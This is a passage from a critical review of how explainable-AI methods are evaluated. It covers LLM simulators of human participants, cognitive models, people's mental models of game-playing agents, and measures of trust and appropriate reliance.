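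Explanations added little to these scores. Three of the four simulators did best with concept explanations, which list words associated with patterns the classifier has learned, but these generally raised scores by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Feature attributions produced a significant gain for only one simulator, and rationales produced none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations. Averaged over simulators and data sets, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time.

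Other checks pointed the same way:

- On one set of film reviews, simulators that knew only the class names gave the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. They were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier.
- One explanation associated dentists with "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the label "dentist". The methods that produced them had the same average score, 71.2%, on those biographies.
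- Instructions to copy the classifier even when the simulator would "otherwise disagree" generally lowered the scores.

Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators probably relied mainly on what they already knew about the task. They add that the simulators may still have used the explanations, which may have contained little new information. People may also gain little from explanations. Across the five methods in Hase and Bansal's study, explanations raised people's accuracy on text by less than 2 points on average, so a small gain alone doesn't show that a simulator is unlike a person.

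Researchers can replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the simulator can't rely on its general knowledge of surgeons and dentists, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues showed this with a dummy explanation that gave the real name for each label and nothing about how the classifier worked. It scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than giving no explanation. When the class names were visible, it differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points.

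They recommend including a dummy explanation of this kind in every anonymised test and adding test items that the classifier gets wrong. They also want researchers to use several simulators, repeat the test on many samples and report the size of the gains. They suggest tasks that are too new or too difficult for a simulator to solve from general knowledge. Some evidence supports this last suggestion, because explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

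All four simulators were fairly small and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may behave differently. Mayne and colleagues' predictors, for example, gained more from explanations, though mostly on tabular data.

### Modelling how people reason

A cognitive model is meant to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their successes. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, began by having 20 students think aloud while they predicted an AI's decisions about cases with five features, such as measurements of a wine. Some students saw feature attributions. Others saw importance scores, which didn't show whether a feature counted for or against a label. The students used four main strategies:

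- They added up the evidence for each label and chose the label with more.
- They looked at the features with the highest scores in this case and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- They chose a few features that seemed to matter in general and recalled similar cases, without using the explanation.
- They looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the features' actual values. This is a mistake, because a feature's importance depends on its value.

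The researchers then wrote a program for each strategy. When a strategy relies on memory, each remembered case gets a weight of

*e*^(−*αd*) ÷ √*t*,

where *d* is how different the case is from the new one, *t* is the time since the person saw it, and *α* is how sensitive the person is to differences. A case from four minutes ago therefore counts half as much as an equally similar case from one minute ago, and the program forgets cases that have faded too far. The probability of a label is its share of the total weight. If someone remembers two good wines with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and a poor one with a weight of 0.3, the program predicts "good" with a probability of 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 75%.

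335 people recruited online each made 72 test predictions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found the strategy and settings that best fitted each person's answers, then created virtual participants with the same mix. The virtual participants' accuracy correlated closely with that of the real ones (0.988). When they broke the results down by strategy on one data set, the correlation was 0.952.

These correlations are less impressive than they seem, because the virtual participants were set up using data from the same people whose accuracy they were supposed to match. A harder test would fit the model to some people and predict the answers of others. A correlation also wouldn't reveal a constant error, such as virtual participants who were always 10 points too accurate.

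CoAX fit individual answers more closely than three standard machine-learning models did. For people shown attributions, it typically gave a probability of about 73% to the answer the person chose, compared with 65% for the best of the other models. For people shown importance scores, the figures were 68% and 55%.

But CoAX has more adjustable settings, which makes a close fit easier. The paper also reports the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra settings; lower scores are better. CoAX scored slightly better than the other models for people given importance scores or no explanation. For people given attributions, it scored 25.7, worse than a small neural network (21.3) and a nearest-neighbour model (22.3), although the paper marks CoAX as the best fit there too.

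The most useful result may be that some people didn't use the explanation. Even when importance scores were on the screen, a strategy that ignored them best fit 22% to 35% of sessions. Random guessing best fit another 14.2% of participants across the whole study. An ordinary trained agent would not reproduce this behavior because it uses whatever information improves its score.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used CoAX to predict the results of experiments they hadn't run on people. In one, as the number of features grew, the virtual participants did worse without explanations but better with attributions. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

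### What a substitute has to do

A simulated participant that ranks explanations as people do can help a researcher decide which ones to test on people. The evidence that simulation can do this is strongest for SimEvals, at least when the gaps between explanations are large, and there is some evidence for Nofshin and colleagues' decision tree. Both teams recommend screening explanations by simulation and then running a human study. Poché and colleagues had no human participants, so their results don't show whether language models rank explanations as people do. In the study with 28 volunteers, explanations helped language models far more than they helped people, though the scoring rule accounts for some of that difference.

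If the researcher wants to know how much an explanation will help, or whom it will mislead, a simulated participant must also make the same errors as people. The SimEvals agents were far too accurate. Nofshin and colleagues' decision tree made errors that people didn't. It sometimes dismissed a small score for a forbidden feature, while people tended to treat any score above zero as a sign that the model had used the feature. CoAX comes closest, but it hasn't yet been shown to predict the errors of new participants.

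A simulated participant's answers must also depend on what the explanation says. Trained agents met this condition on several tasks, where they did much better with some explanations than with none. Results for prompted language models vary so much between tasks that researchers need to check each time. They could give the simulated participant false explanations, or explanations of a different model, and see whether its accuracy falls. This check doesn't require any human participants.

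## Testing a person's mental model of an AI agent

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works, built from experience with it. People use their mental model to predict what the system will do, so prediction tests measure it indirectly. Researchers who study game-playing agents often want to know what people believe the agent is trying to achieve, what they think it takes into account, and where these beliefs are wrong.

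One correct prediction is weak evidence that a person has an accurate mental model of an agent. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a game in which an agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects and must attack one of them at every decision. Someone who picks an object at random has a 25% chance of predicting the attack, and someone who follows a mistaken rule can do much better than that. At the sixth decision, one participant expected the tank to attack the enemy with the lowest health, and it did. Another participant had used the same rule at the fourth decision and was wrong, because the tank attacked a fort instead.

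A series of varied predictions is much better evidence than a single one. Suppose a person's rule matches the agent on 60% of decisions. She has a 60% chance of getting one prediction right, but only about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting ten right in a row if the decisions are unrelated.

### Four ways to elicit a mental model

Asking people to predict the agent's next action is quick, and the answers are easy to score. But the score doesn't show why someone was right or wrong, so Anderson and colleagues also asked people to explain each prediction.

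Researchers can instead ask people to describe how the agent decides, and score the description against a rubric, a list of ideas that a good answer should contain. This can reveal a misunderstanding that no prediction exposed. But people may leave out things they know, or know things they can't put into words, as may have happened with some of the good predictors in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

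Questions about causes are more specific. A researcher might ask why the tank attacked the fort, and whether it would still have done so if the fort had been an ally. People then have to address a point they could have skipped in a free description, but the question can also suggest ideas to them, since they may not have been thinking about causes at all. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, had 20 students watch a recorded game in pairs and try to make sense of a player they believed was an AI but who was really a human professional. Over 70% of the questions they asked aloud were about what was happening, and only 10% were about why the player did or didn't do something.

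The cheapest method is to have people rate their own understanding, but their sense of it can be badly wrong.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson and colleagues tested 124 students who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course. The agent in the game gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies. It had learned to play by trial and error over 30,000 games. At each of 14 decisions, participants saw the game map, predicted the agent's attack, and then saw what the agent did. One group saw only this, while the other groups also saw a saliency map, a set of reward bars, or both.

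Software made the saliency maps by changing one thing about the situation, such as removing a tank or altering an object's health, and measuring how much the agent's estimate of its future score changed. The more the estimate changed, the brighter the object appeared on the map. Anderson and colleagues told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

The reward bars split that estimate into six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. The agent's estimate for action *a* in situation *s* is the sum of the bars,

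*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*),

where *c* runs over the six types, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that attacking a fort has bars of +120 for harm to enemies and −30 for harm to allies, while attacking a tank has +70 and −5. The totals are 90 and 65, so the agent attacks the fort, and the bars show that it does so despite the larger expected cost to its allies.

After the last decision, participants described the agent's method in writing. Two researchers independently checked a fifth of the descriptions for 18 ideas. They agreed more than 80% of the time, and one of them checked the remaining descriptions. Four basic ideas, including that the agent tries to maximise its score, were worth 25% each. A description earned a little extra for finer points, such as saying that the agent considers its *future* score, and lost a little for errors, such as saying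 that it tries to preserve its own health.

People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005). When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, those who saw the bars scored significantly higher (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps found no significant difference (p = .086). Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations, but they report no direct comparison between seeing both and seeing reward bars alone, so it is unclear how much the maps added.

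The content of the descriptions is more informative than the totals. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. This is not very surprising, because the bars display the agent's expected score, so a participant could earn the marks by repeating what was on the screen. More impressively, eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates. The estimates included penalties for harming allies even when the agent was about to attack an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked at random and hit allies during training. The trained agent apparently never attacked an ally if it had another option, so a test of predictions alone would have been unlikely to reveal that these people had found the flaw.

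The evidence for a special benefit from saliency maps is weaker. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death had seen the maps. But about half of all participants had seen them, so ten or more of the 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

Success at prediction depended heavily on the situation:

| Situation | Decisions | Result |
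|---|---|---|
| Explanations seemed unnecessary | 2, 3, 5, 13 | At least 75% of people with no explanation were right |
| Agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | 10, 12 | Every group did no better than chance |
| Agent attacked elsewhere instead of saving an ally | 4, for example | Every group did no better than chance |
| People with both explanations seemed overloaded | 6, 9, 11 | People with both did worst, and people with neither did best |

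At the tenth decision, nobody who saw only the reward bars predicted the agent's choice correctly. Anderson and colleagues think these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. At the fourth decision, most people expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening an ally, but it chose the fort. Anderson and colleagues report that 19 people predicted this correctly, 68% of whom had seen reward bars. They also report that 77% of people were wrong, which would leave nearly 30 who were right.

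At every decision, people who had both explanations needed more extra time than the maps and the bars added separately. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined.

The group that wrote the best descriptions did not predict better overall. The rubric gave credit for general ideas, but to make a prediction people had to weigh those ideas against each other on a particular map. Someone can know that the agent acts to gain points and that its health matters without knowing which will decide its next attack.

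### Predicting a StarCraft II agent

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, found clearer gains in prediction. Their agent played a cut-down version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack. They recruited 120 people online and divided them equally between four conditions:

- no explanation, only video of the game;
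- "relevant variable" explanations, an older method that names a quantity the action is likely to increase;
- causal explanations, which connect an action to its immediate effect and to the agent's goal;
- detailed causal explanations, which also include the smaller actions involved.

The causal explanations came from a diagram of causes and effects that the agent's designers have to provide. For example, if a participant asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks, the answer is that it did so to have more supply depots, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

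Participants watched five clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about each. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. In four of these, the agent's reasons were like ones participants had already seen, but with different numbers. Participants did slightly worse on the other four, which required them to combine explanations from different clips.

A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16. The right-hand column below comes from a second analysis in which "I don't know" earned 0.

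| Explanation | Average score | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

The causal group scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation, by 2.4 points (95% interval 0.5 to 4.3, p = .006), and significantly higher than the relevant-variable group (p = .034). The group given detailed causal explanations did not score significantly higher than the group with no explanation (p = .097).

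These scores look higher than they are, because someone who answers "I don't know" every time gets 8. Compared with that, each correct prediction adds a point and each wrong one subtracts a point, so

score = 8 + correct predictions − wrong predictions.

The causal group therefore averaged 2.9 more correct predictions than wrong ones, and the group with no explanation only about 0.5 more.

The scoring also affects when participants should guess. A participant whose chance of being right is *p* scores 2*p* points on average by guessing and 1 point for certain by admitting ignorance, so guessing raises her expected score only if *p* is above 50%. Suppose there are three possible actions and she is 40% sure of one. She knows something, since a blind guess would be right only a third of the time, but guessing would give her just 0.8 points on average. Over eight clips like this, she would average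 6.4 points by always guessing, while someone with the same knowledge who always admitted ignorance would get 8. The score therefore partly measures willingness to guess, and an explanation could change it by making people more willing to guess without teaching them anything.

That hardly mattered in this experiment, because almost everyone guessed. When Madumal and colleagues gave no credit for "I don't know", the group averages fell by 0.1 points at most. With 30 people per group, the changes correspond to about six uses of "I don't know" in 960 answers. Participants earned a flat $8.50, so they had no financial reason to avoid guessing. A more serious problem is that the chance score is uncertain, because the paper doesn't make clear whether people chose between three actions or only two, with "I don't know" as the third option. If there were two, the 53% scored without explanations is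 about what random guessing would achieve.

Participants also rated causal explanations significantly more complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying than relevant-variable ones. Compared with no explanation, causal explanations rated significantly higher only on sufficient detail. Ratings of how well people understood did not differ significantly in either comparison, even though the causal group predicted better than both of the others. The explanations also did not significantly change trust, which participants rated by how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more experience with the agent, or that it may not be a trustworthy StarCraft II player, in which case a better mental model would be no reason to trust it more.

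A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), first had 30 people explain the agent's behaviour in their own words. Their 240 explanations mostly referred to a later action that depended on the current one. The paper's "distal" explanations therefore name that later action, such as saying that the agent trains soldiers so that it can attack. Ninety people then went through three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each. The table shows the share of correct answers.

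| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in every scenario, but significantly better than causal ones only in the joint building task. In that task, participants had to say what they would do next to help the agent, rather than predict the agent's own action. This is closer to how someone might use an explanation, but it tests a different skill, and an explanation that names a coming step may have nearly given away the answer. The older causal explanations did less well than in the first experiment. They were significantly better than none only in the fight scenario (p = .019), and a second test of that difference gave p = .056.

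### When a prediction is nearly right

The tank had four possible targets, but many agents have far more options. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) used a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. After watching an agent play three games, 86 people tried to predict four of its moves in another game.

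Of the 86 people, 10 named the exact square for the first move, 3 for the second, 3 for the third and 80 for the last. The last move won the game, so almost anyone who knew the rules could predict it without knowing anything about this agent. For the second move, 53 people named the same wrong square, which the agent ranked among its four best. Right-or-wrong scoring gave them no credit, just as it would have if they had chosen the square the agent ranked lowest.

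Koujalgi and colleagues propose three measures that give partial credit, all based on the agent's own evaluation of its options:

- Loss in rank is the number of places between the agent's move and the predicted move in the agent's ranking.
- Loss in value is the difference between the values that the agent gives to the two moves.
- Modified rank-biased overlap scores a whole group of people. It ranks the moves by how many people predicted each one, and measures how well this ranking agrees with the agent's, especially near the top.

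Here, the value of a move is the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The agent's best and second-best squares were worth 0.2118 and 0.2009 for the first prediction, and 0.2438 and 0.2011 for the second. Anyone who named the second-best square was one place off both times, but the loss in value was only 0.011 the first time and 0.043 the second. It seems harsh to mark a person down much for the first miss, because the two squares were nearly tied.

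Partial credit describes people's errors better, but it didn't reveal much about the explanations. Participants had seen none, some or all of three charts of the agent's evaluations, which made eight groups of about 11. The only significant difference was in loss in rank on the first prediction (p = .042), where people who had seen one pair of charts were off by 15.4 places on average and the other groups by 5.1 to 10.6. With several tests, this result could well be due to chance. Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed the predictions from the tank game and found no significant difference between the four groups, either by rank (p = .59) or by value (p = .87).

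Another problem is that people can earn partial credit just by playing well. If the agent is good at the game, a strong player who ignores the agent's habits will often name a sensible move that is close to the agent's choice. The method also requires a value or rank for the alternatives, which is hard to get when there are too many to evaluate. The full game of StarCraft II, for example, has about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step. A language-model agent that can write any message or command next would present the same difficulty.

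### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of someone who is surprised to find that she can't explain how a toilet works.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated the illusion in experiments. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these items work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings than at the start.

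People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so their loss of confidence after a hard test is unlikely to be due only to general discouragement. One likely reason for the overestimation is that people who can name the parts of a device mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They may also answer an easier question than the researcher intended. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "how does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Researchers who ask people to rate their understanding of an AI system should therefore specify whether they mean how to use the system or how it reaches its outputs.

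Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people without technical training who read AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on an imaginary loan website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The AI combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which used seven facts about the borrower. The researchers used SHAP to calculate how much each fact contributed to the estimate, and a table shaded the facts accordingly. Forty people did the study with a researcher present, and another 107 did it online.

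Participants felt they understood the AI less well after the researchers tested their understanding. Chromik and colleagues had predicted this because each row of shading explains only one decision and leaves the reader to work out the general pattern. In the bank example, a reader who sees several approvals with "income" heavily shaded may feel she understands the model. Until someone asks, she may not notice that she doesn't know what happens to a high earner with large debts.

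People lowered their first ratings after a closer look, but the drop doesn't show that their later ratings were accurate. It does show that the order of questions matters. If one group rates its understanding before a test and another group after it, a difference between their ratings may come from the timing rather than the explanations.

### Knowing when an AI is wrong

A person can also have a mental model of an AI's mistakes without knowing how the AI works. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with a game set on an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin advises the player on whether the object is defective. The player can accept the advice or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if Marvin is wrong, while computing earns nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is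 right, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%.

The researchers randomized the rule for what counts as defective, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. To earn money, players had to learn Marvin's error boundary, which separates the cases he gets right from those he gets wrong. This differs from a decision boundary, which separates cases that get different outputs.

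The decision boundary of the bank's model is the rule about income and debt, and someone who knows that rule can predict every approval. But that person won't know which approvals are mistakes without also knowing which borrowers fail to repay. Perhaps the model goes wrong mainly with seasonal workers, whose incomes are above 40 only on paper. A loan officer could learn from experience to double-check seasonal workers without ever learning the rule. She would do badly on a forward-simulation test but would know what matters most for catching the model's errors.

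Bansal and colleagues' players did learn, but unevenly. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker playing it first lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those. She then made several mistakes on small blue circles before she learned to override Marvin on those too. Later she made another mistake on a small red circle, and only then seems to have realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. If a researcher had tested her early on with only small red circles, her mental model would have seemed perfect.

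Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one simple rule, such as "red and square", than when the errors followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Players generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues also report that errors were easier to learn when they followed the rule every time. Each condition had 25 people, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless workers. This probably also removed some people who tried and failed to learn the boundary, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

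Real errors are seldom as regular as "small circles". A model may use information that its user can't see, so two cases can look identical to her even though the model is right about only one of them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well the AI performs on particular groups of cases, rather than leaving them to learn about its errors by trial and error. How people cope with different kinds of error is still a fairly open question, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

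## Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

The loan officer who has learned to double-check seasonal workers accepts most of the model's recommendations and overrides a few. Researchers testing an explanation on her can measure stated trust by asking how much she trusts the model, reliance by counting how often she takes its advice, and appropriate reliance by checking whether she takes the advice that is right. An explanation can raise one of these without raising the others.

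Stated trust is the easiest kind of trust to measure. The Frogger participants reported it when they rated their confidence in the character. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people reviewed loan applications with two AIs, one right about 90% of the time and the other about 65%. Their average trust on a five-point scale rose from 2.98 with no explanation to 4.22 with an explanation they could question. The game logged every decision, but the reported results are all ratings, so they don't show whether explanations helped people catch more of the worse AI's mistakes. The sample was also small, with only about four people in each of the four conditions.

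To measure appropriate reliance, a researcher needs to know which advice was right, and then needs two error rates:

over-reliance = P(follow | AI wrong)

under-reliance = P(reject | AI right).

Suppose two loan officers, Ada and Ben, each get 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 80 are right.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
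| Reliance | 80% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 68% |

Ada and Ben rely on the AI equally often. But Ada follows right advice 50 percentage points more often than wrong advice, while Ben follows both at the same rate, so his choice of which recommendations to reject is no better than chance.

Either error rate can mislead on its own. Someone who rejects everything has no over-reliance, and someone who accepts everything has no under-reliance.

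### More following without better judgement

Suppose an explanation makes people follow an AI's advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, roughly as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reported. The AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and people follow 70% of its advice without the explanation and 90% with it.

In a yes-or-no decision, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, then

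accuracy = *a* × P(follow | AI right) + (1 − *a*) × P(reject | AI wrong).

Without the explanation, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. With it, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. A researcher could truthfully report that the explanation improved decisions by 12 percentage points. But people are no better at telling good advice from bad, and over-reliance has risen from 70% to 90%. The gain comes entirely from people accepting more advice from an AI that is usually right. An instruction to always follow the AI would have raised accuracy to 80% if people obeyed it.

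The same explanation would lower people's accuracy with a worse AI. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, their accuracy would fall from 46% to 42%. If it were right exactly half the time, their accuracy would be 50% with or without the explanation.

A different explanation might lead people to follow 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice from the AI that is right 80% of the time. Overall reliance is then 72%, barely above the original 70%, yet accuracy is 76%. A researcher who measured only how often people followed the AI would conclude that this explanation did almost nothing and that the other one worked well.

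Even 76% is worse than the 80% people would get by always following the AI. To beat 80%, they must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice, because the AI gives right advice four times as often. Ada does this by rejecting 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. This standard is demanding, and it becomes harder to meet as the AI improves.

### How studies mix the measures

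Researchers use the word "trust" for several of these quantities. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures trust both by people's ratings and by how often they change their answers to match the model's. Other researchers call reliance "demonstrated trust". Two papers that report higher trust may therefore have measured different things.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. They found three competing ways of classifying the same behaviour. The traditional view compares the final decision with the AI's advice, as the two error rates above do. The appropriateness view also uses the answer people gave before seeing the advice, and counts only cases where either that first answer or the advice was right, but not both. The dominance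 view classifies reliance by whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
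| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

In the first row, someone who takes good advice and corrects a mistake is relying appropriately under one view and "over-relying" under another. The disagreement in the last two rows is more substantive. A loan officer who would have approved an applicant anyway may not be relying at all on an AI that also recommends approval. Under the traditional view, she counts as following the AI, which can make people look more reliant than they are.

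The appropriateness view avoids this by using two different rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. Measuring these rates requires people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. This could change their behaviour, because people who have already worked on a problem may treat advice more critically than people who see it straight away.

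The measures also varied a lot. Thirteen experiments measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance without under-reliance, although some of these may also have used relative AI reliance. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they switched to its answer. Neither count depends on whether the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis excluded papers that used only counts like these, so measurement in the wider literature is probably less careful.

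### The 2026 experiment on false trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people who can't check an answer themselves. The problems were maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an argument about such a problem but would rarely be able to solve it.

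Each person judged a language model's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw the answers in a different form:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with the model's reasoning trace, the long text that it generated before answering;
- the answer with a summary of that trace;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct;
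- the answer with arguments that it might be correct and arguments that it might be incorrect.

DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and traces. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations and the arguments for and against, and a third model wrote the summaries. Participants judged whether the answer to each problem was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a $3 fee. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random.

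| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Only the one-sided explanation raised it, by about 4 percentage points. Reasoning traces left it unchanged, summaries lowered it by about 3 points, and arguments for and against lowered it by about 7.

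Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations made people accept answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only the arguments for and against helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fit this well. Traces and one-sided explanations both raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, far more than they raised acceptance of wrong ones. Measured by the difference in the last column, people with traces distinguished right from wrong answers as well as people with arguments for and against. Summaries, like the arguments for and against, helped people judge both right and wrong answers better than the bare answer did.

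Some of the confusion comes from the paper's definition of false trust as the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong, whereas over-reliance is the share of *wrong* answers that people accept. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation. It fell to 43.9% with a one-sided explanation, even though they accepted more wrong answers, because their acceptance of right answers rose by more. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 80% of the time, false trust would stay at 20% while over-reliance rose from 70% to 90%.

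The experiment is also small for these comparisons. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point advantage of the arguments for and against has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. That margin could be larger because the answers came from only about 25 people. Acceptance of right answers rose with traces by slightly more than the margin of error for that comparison, before any correction for the number of comparisons. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for their main results. The data don't establish that the arguments for and against reduce over-reliance, though the idea is promising.

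People's sense of being helped was a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped them. Asked whether the AI's reasoning helped them understand how it reached its answer, people said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet the model that wrote the one-sided explanations saw only the question and the answer, so it had no information about how the other model had reached that answer. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56%, against 67%). They may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

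### Explaining house prices with ranges

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the output. For example, the AI's price for a house would be €50,000 lower if the living area were 92 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as 85 to 95 square metres, so it covers many possible houses.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two in an online experiment with 236 people. Some participants saw single-point counterfactuals, some saw intervals, some saw importance scores for the features of the house, and a control group saw no explanation. Everyone went through three stages:

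1. For 20 houses, they saw the house's features, the AI's price and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's price. Afterwards they saw both prices and any explanation.
3. For 30 more houses, they saw only features and chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. In half of these, the researchers hid three of the ten features.

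In the first stage, people with interval explanations estimated the true price significantly better than the control group. In the third, people with interval explanations chose the AI significantly more often when all the features were visible. When some features were hidden, people in every group chose the AI most of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference. Single-point counterfactuals and importance scores had no significant effect at any stage. But the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, so the paper's claim that intervals are clearly superior is too strong.

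Röber and colleagues count the better estimates in the first stage as better understanding of the model. That is generous, because the AI's price was on the screen and people could improve their estimates just by relying on it more. The second stage tested understanding more directly by asking people to predict the AI's price, and the groups didn't differ significantly. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that intervals increased reliance than that they improved people's mental model of the AI.

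The extra reliance may still have been sensible, because in the third stage people's own estimates tended to be further from the true price than the AI's. But people chose which houses to estimate and which to leave to the AI, so the two sets could differ in difficulty. Röber and colleagues also used only one AI with one level of accuracy. A researcher would have to pair interval explanations with an inaccurate AI too, and see whether people still chose it, to find out whether the explanations produce warranted reliance.

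### Showing people what the AI gets wrong

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether telling people about an AI's weaknesses makes them more careful. The study involved 418 people in the UK and an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. The researchers wanted to see whether people's trust would be well calibrated, meaning that it matched how well the AI performed.

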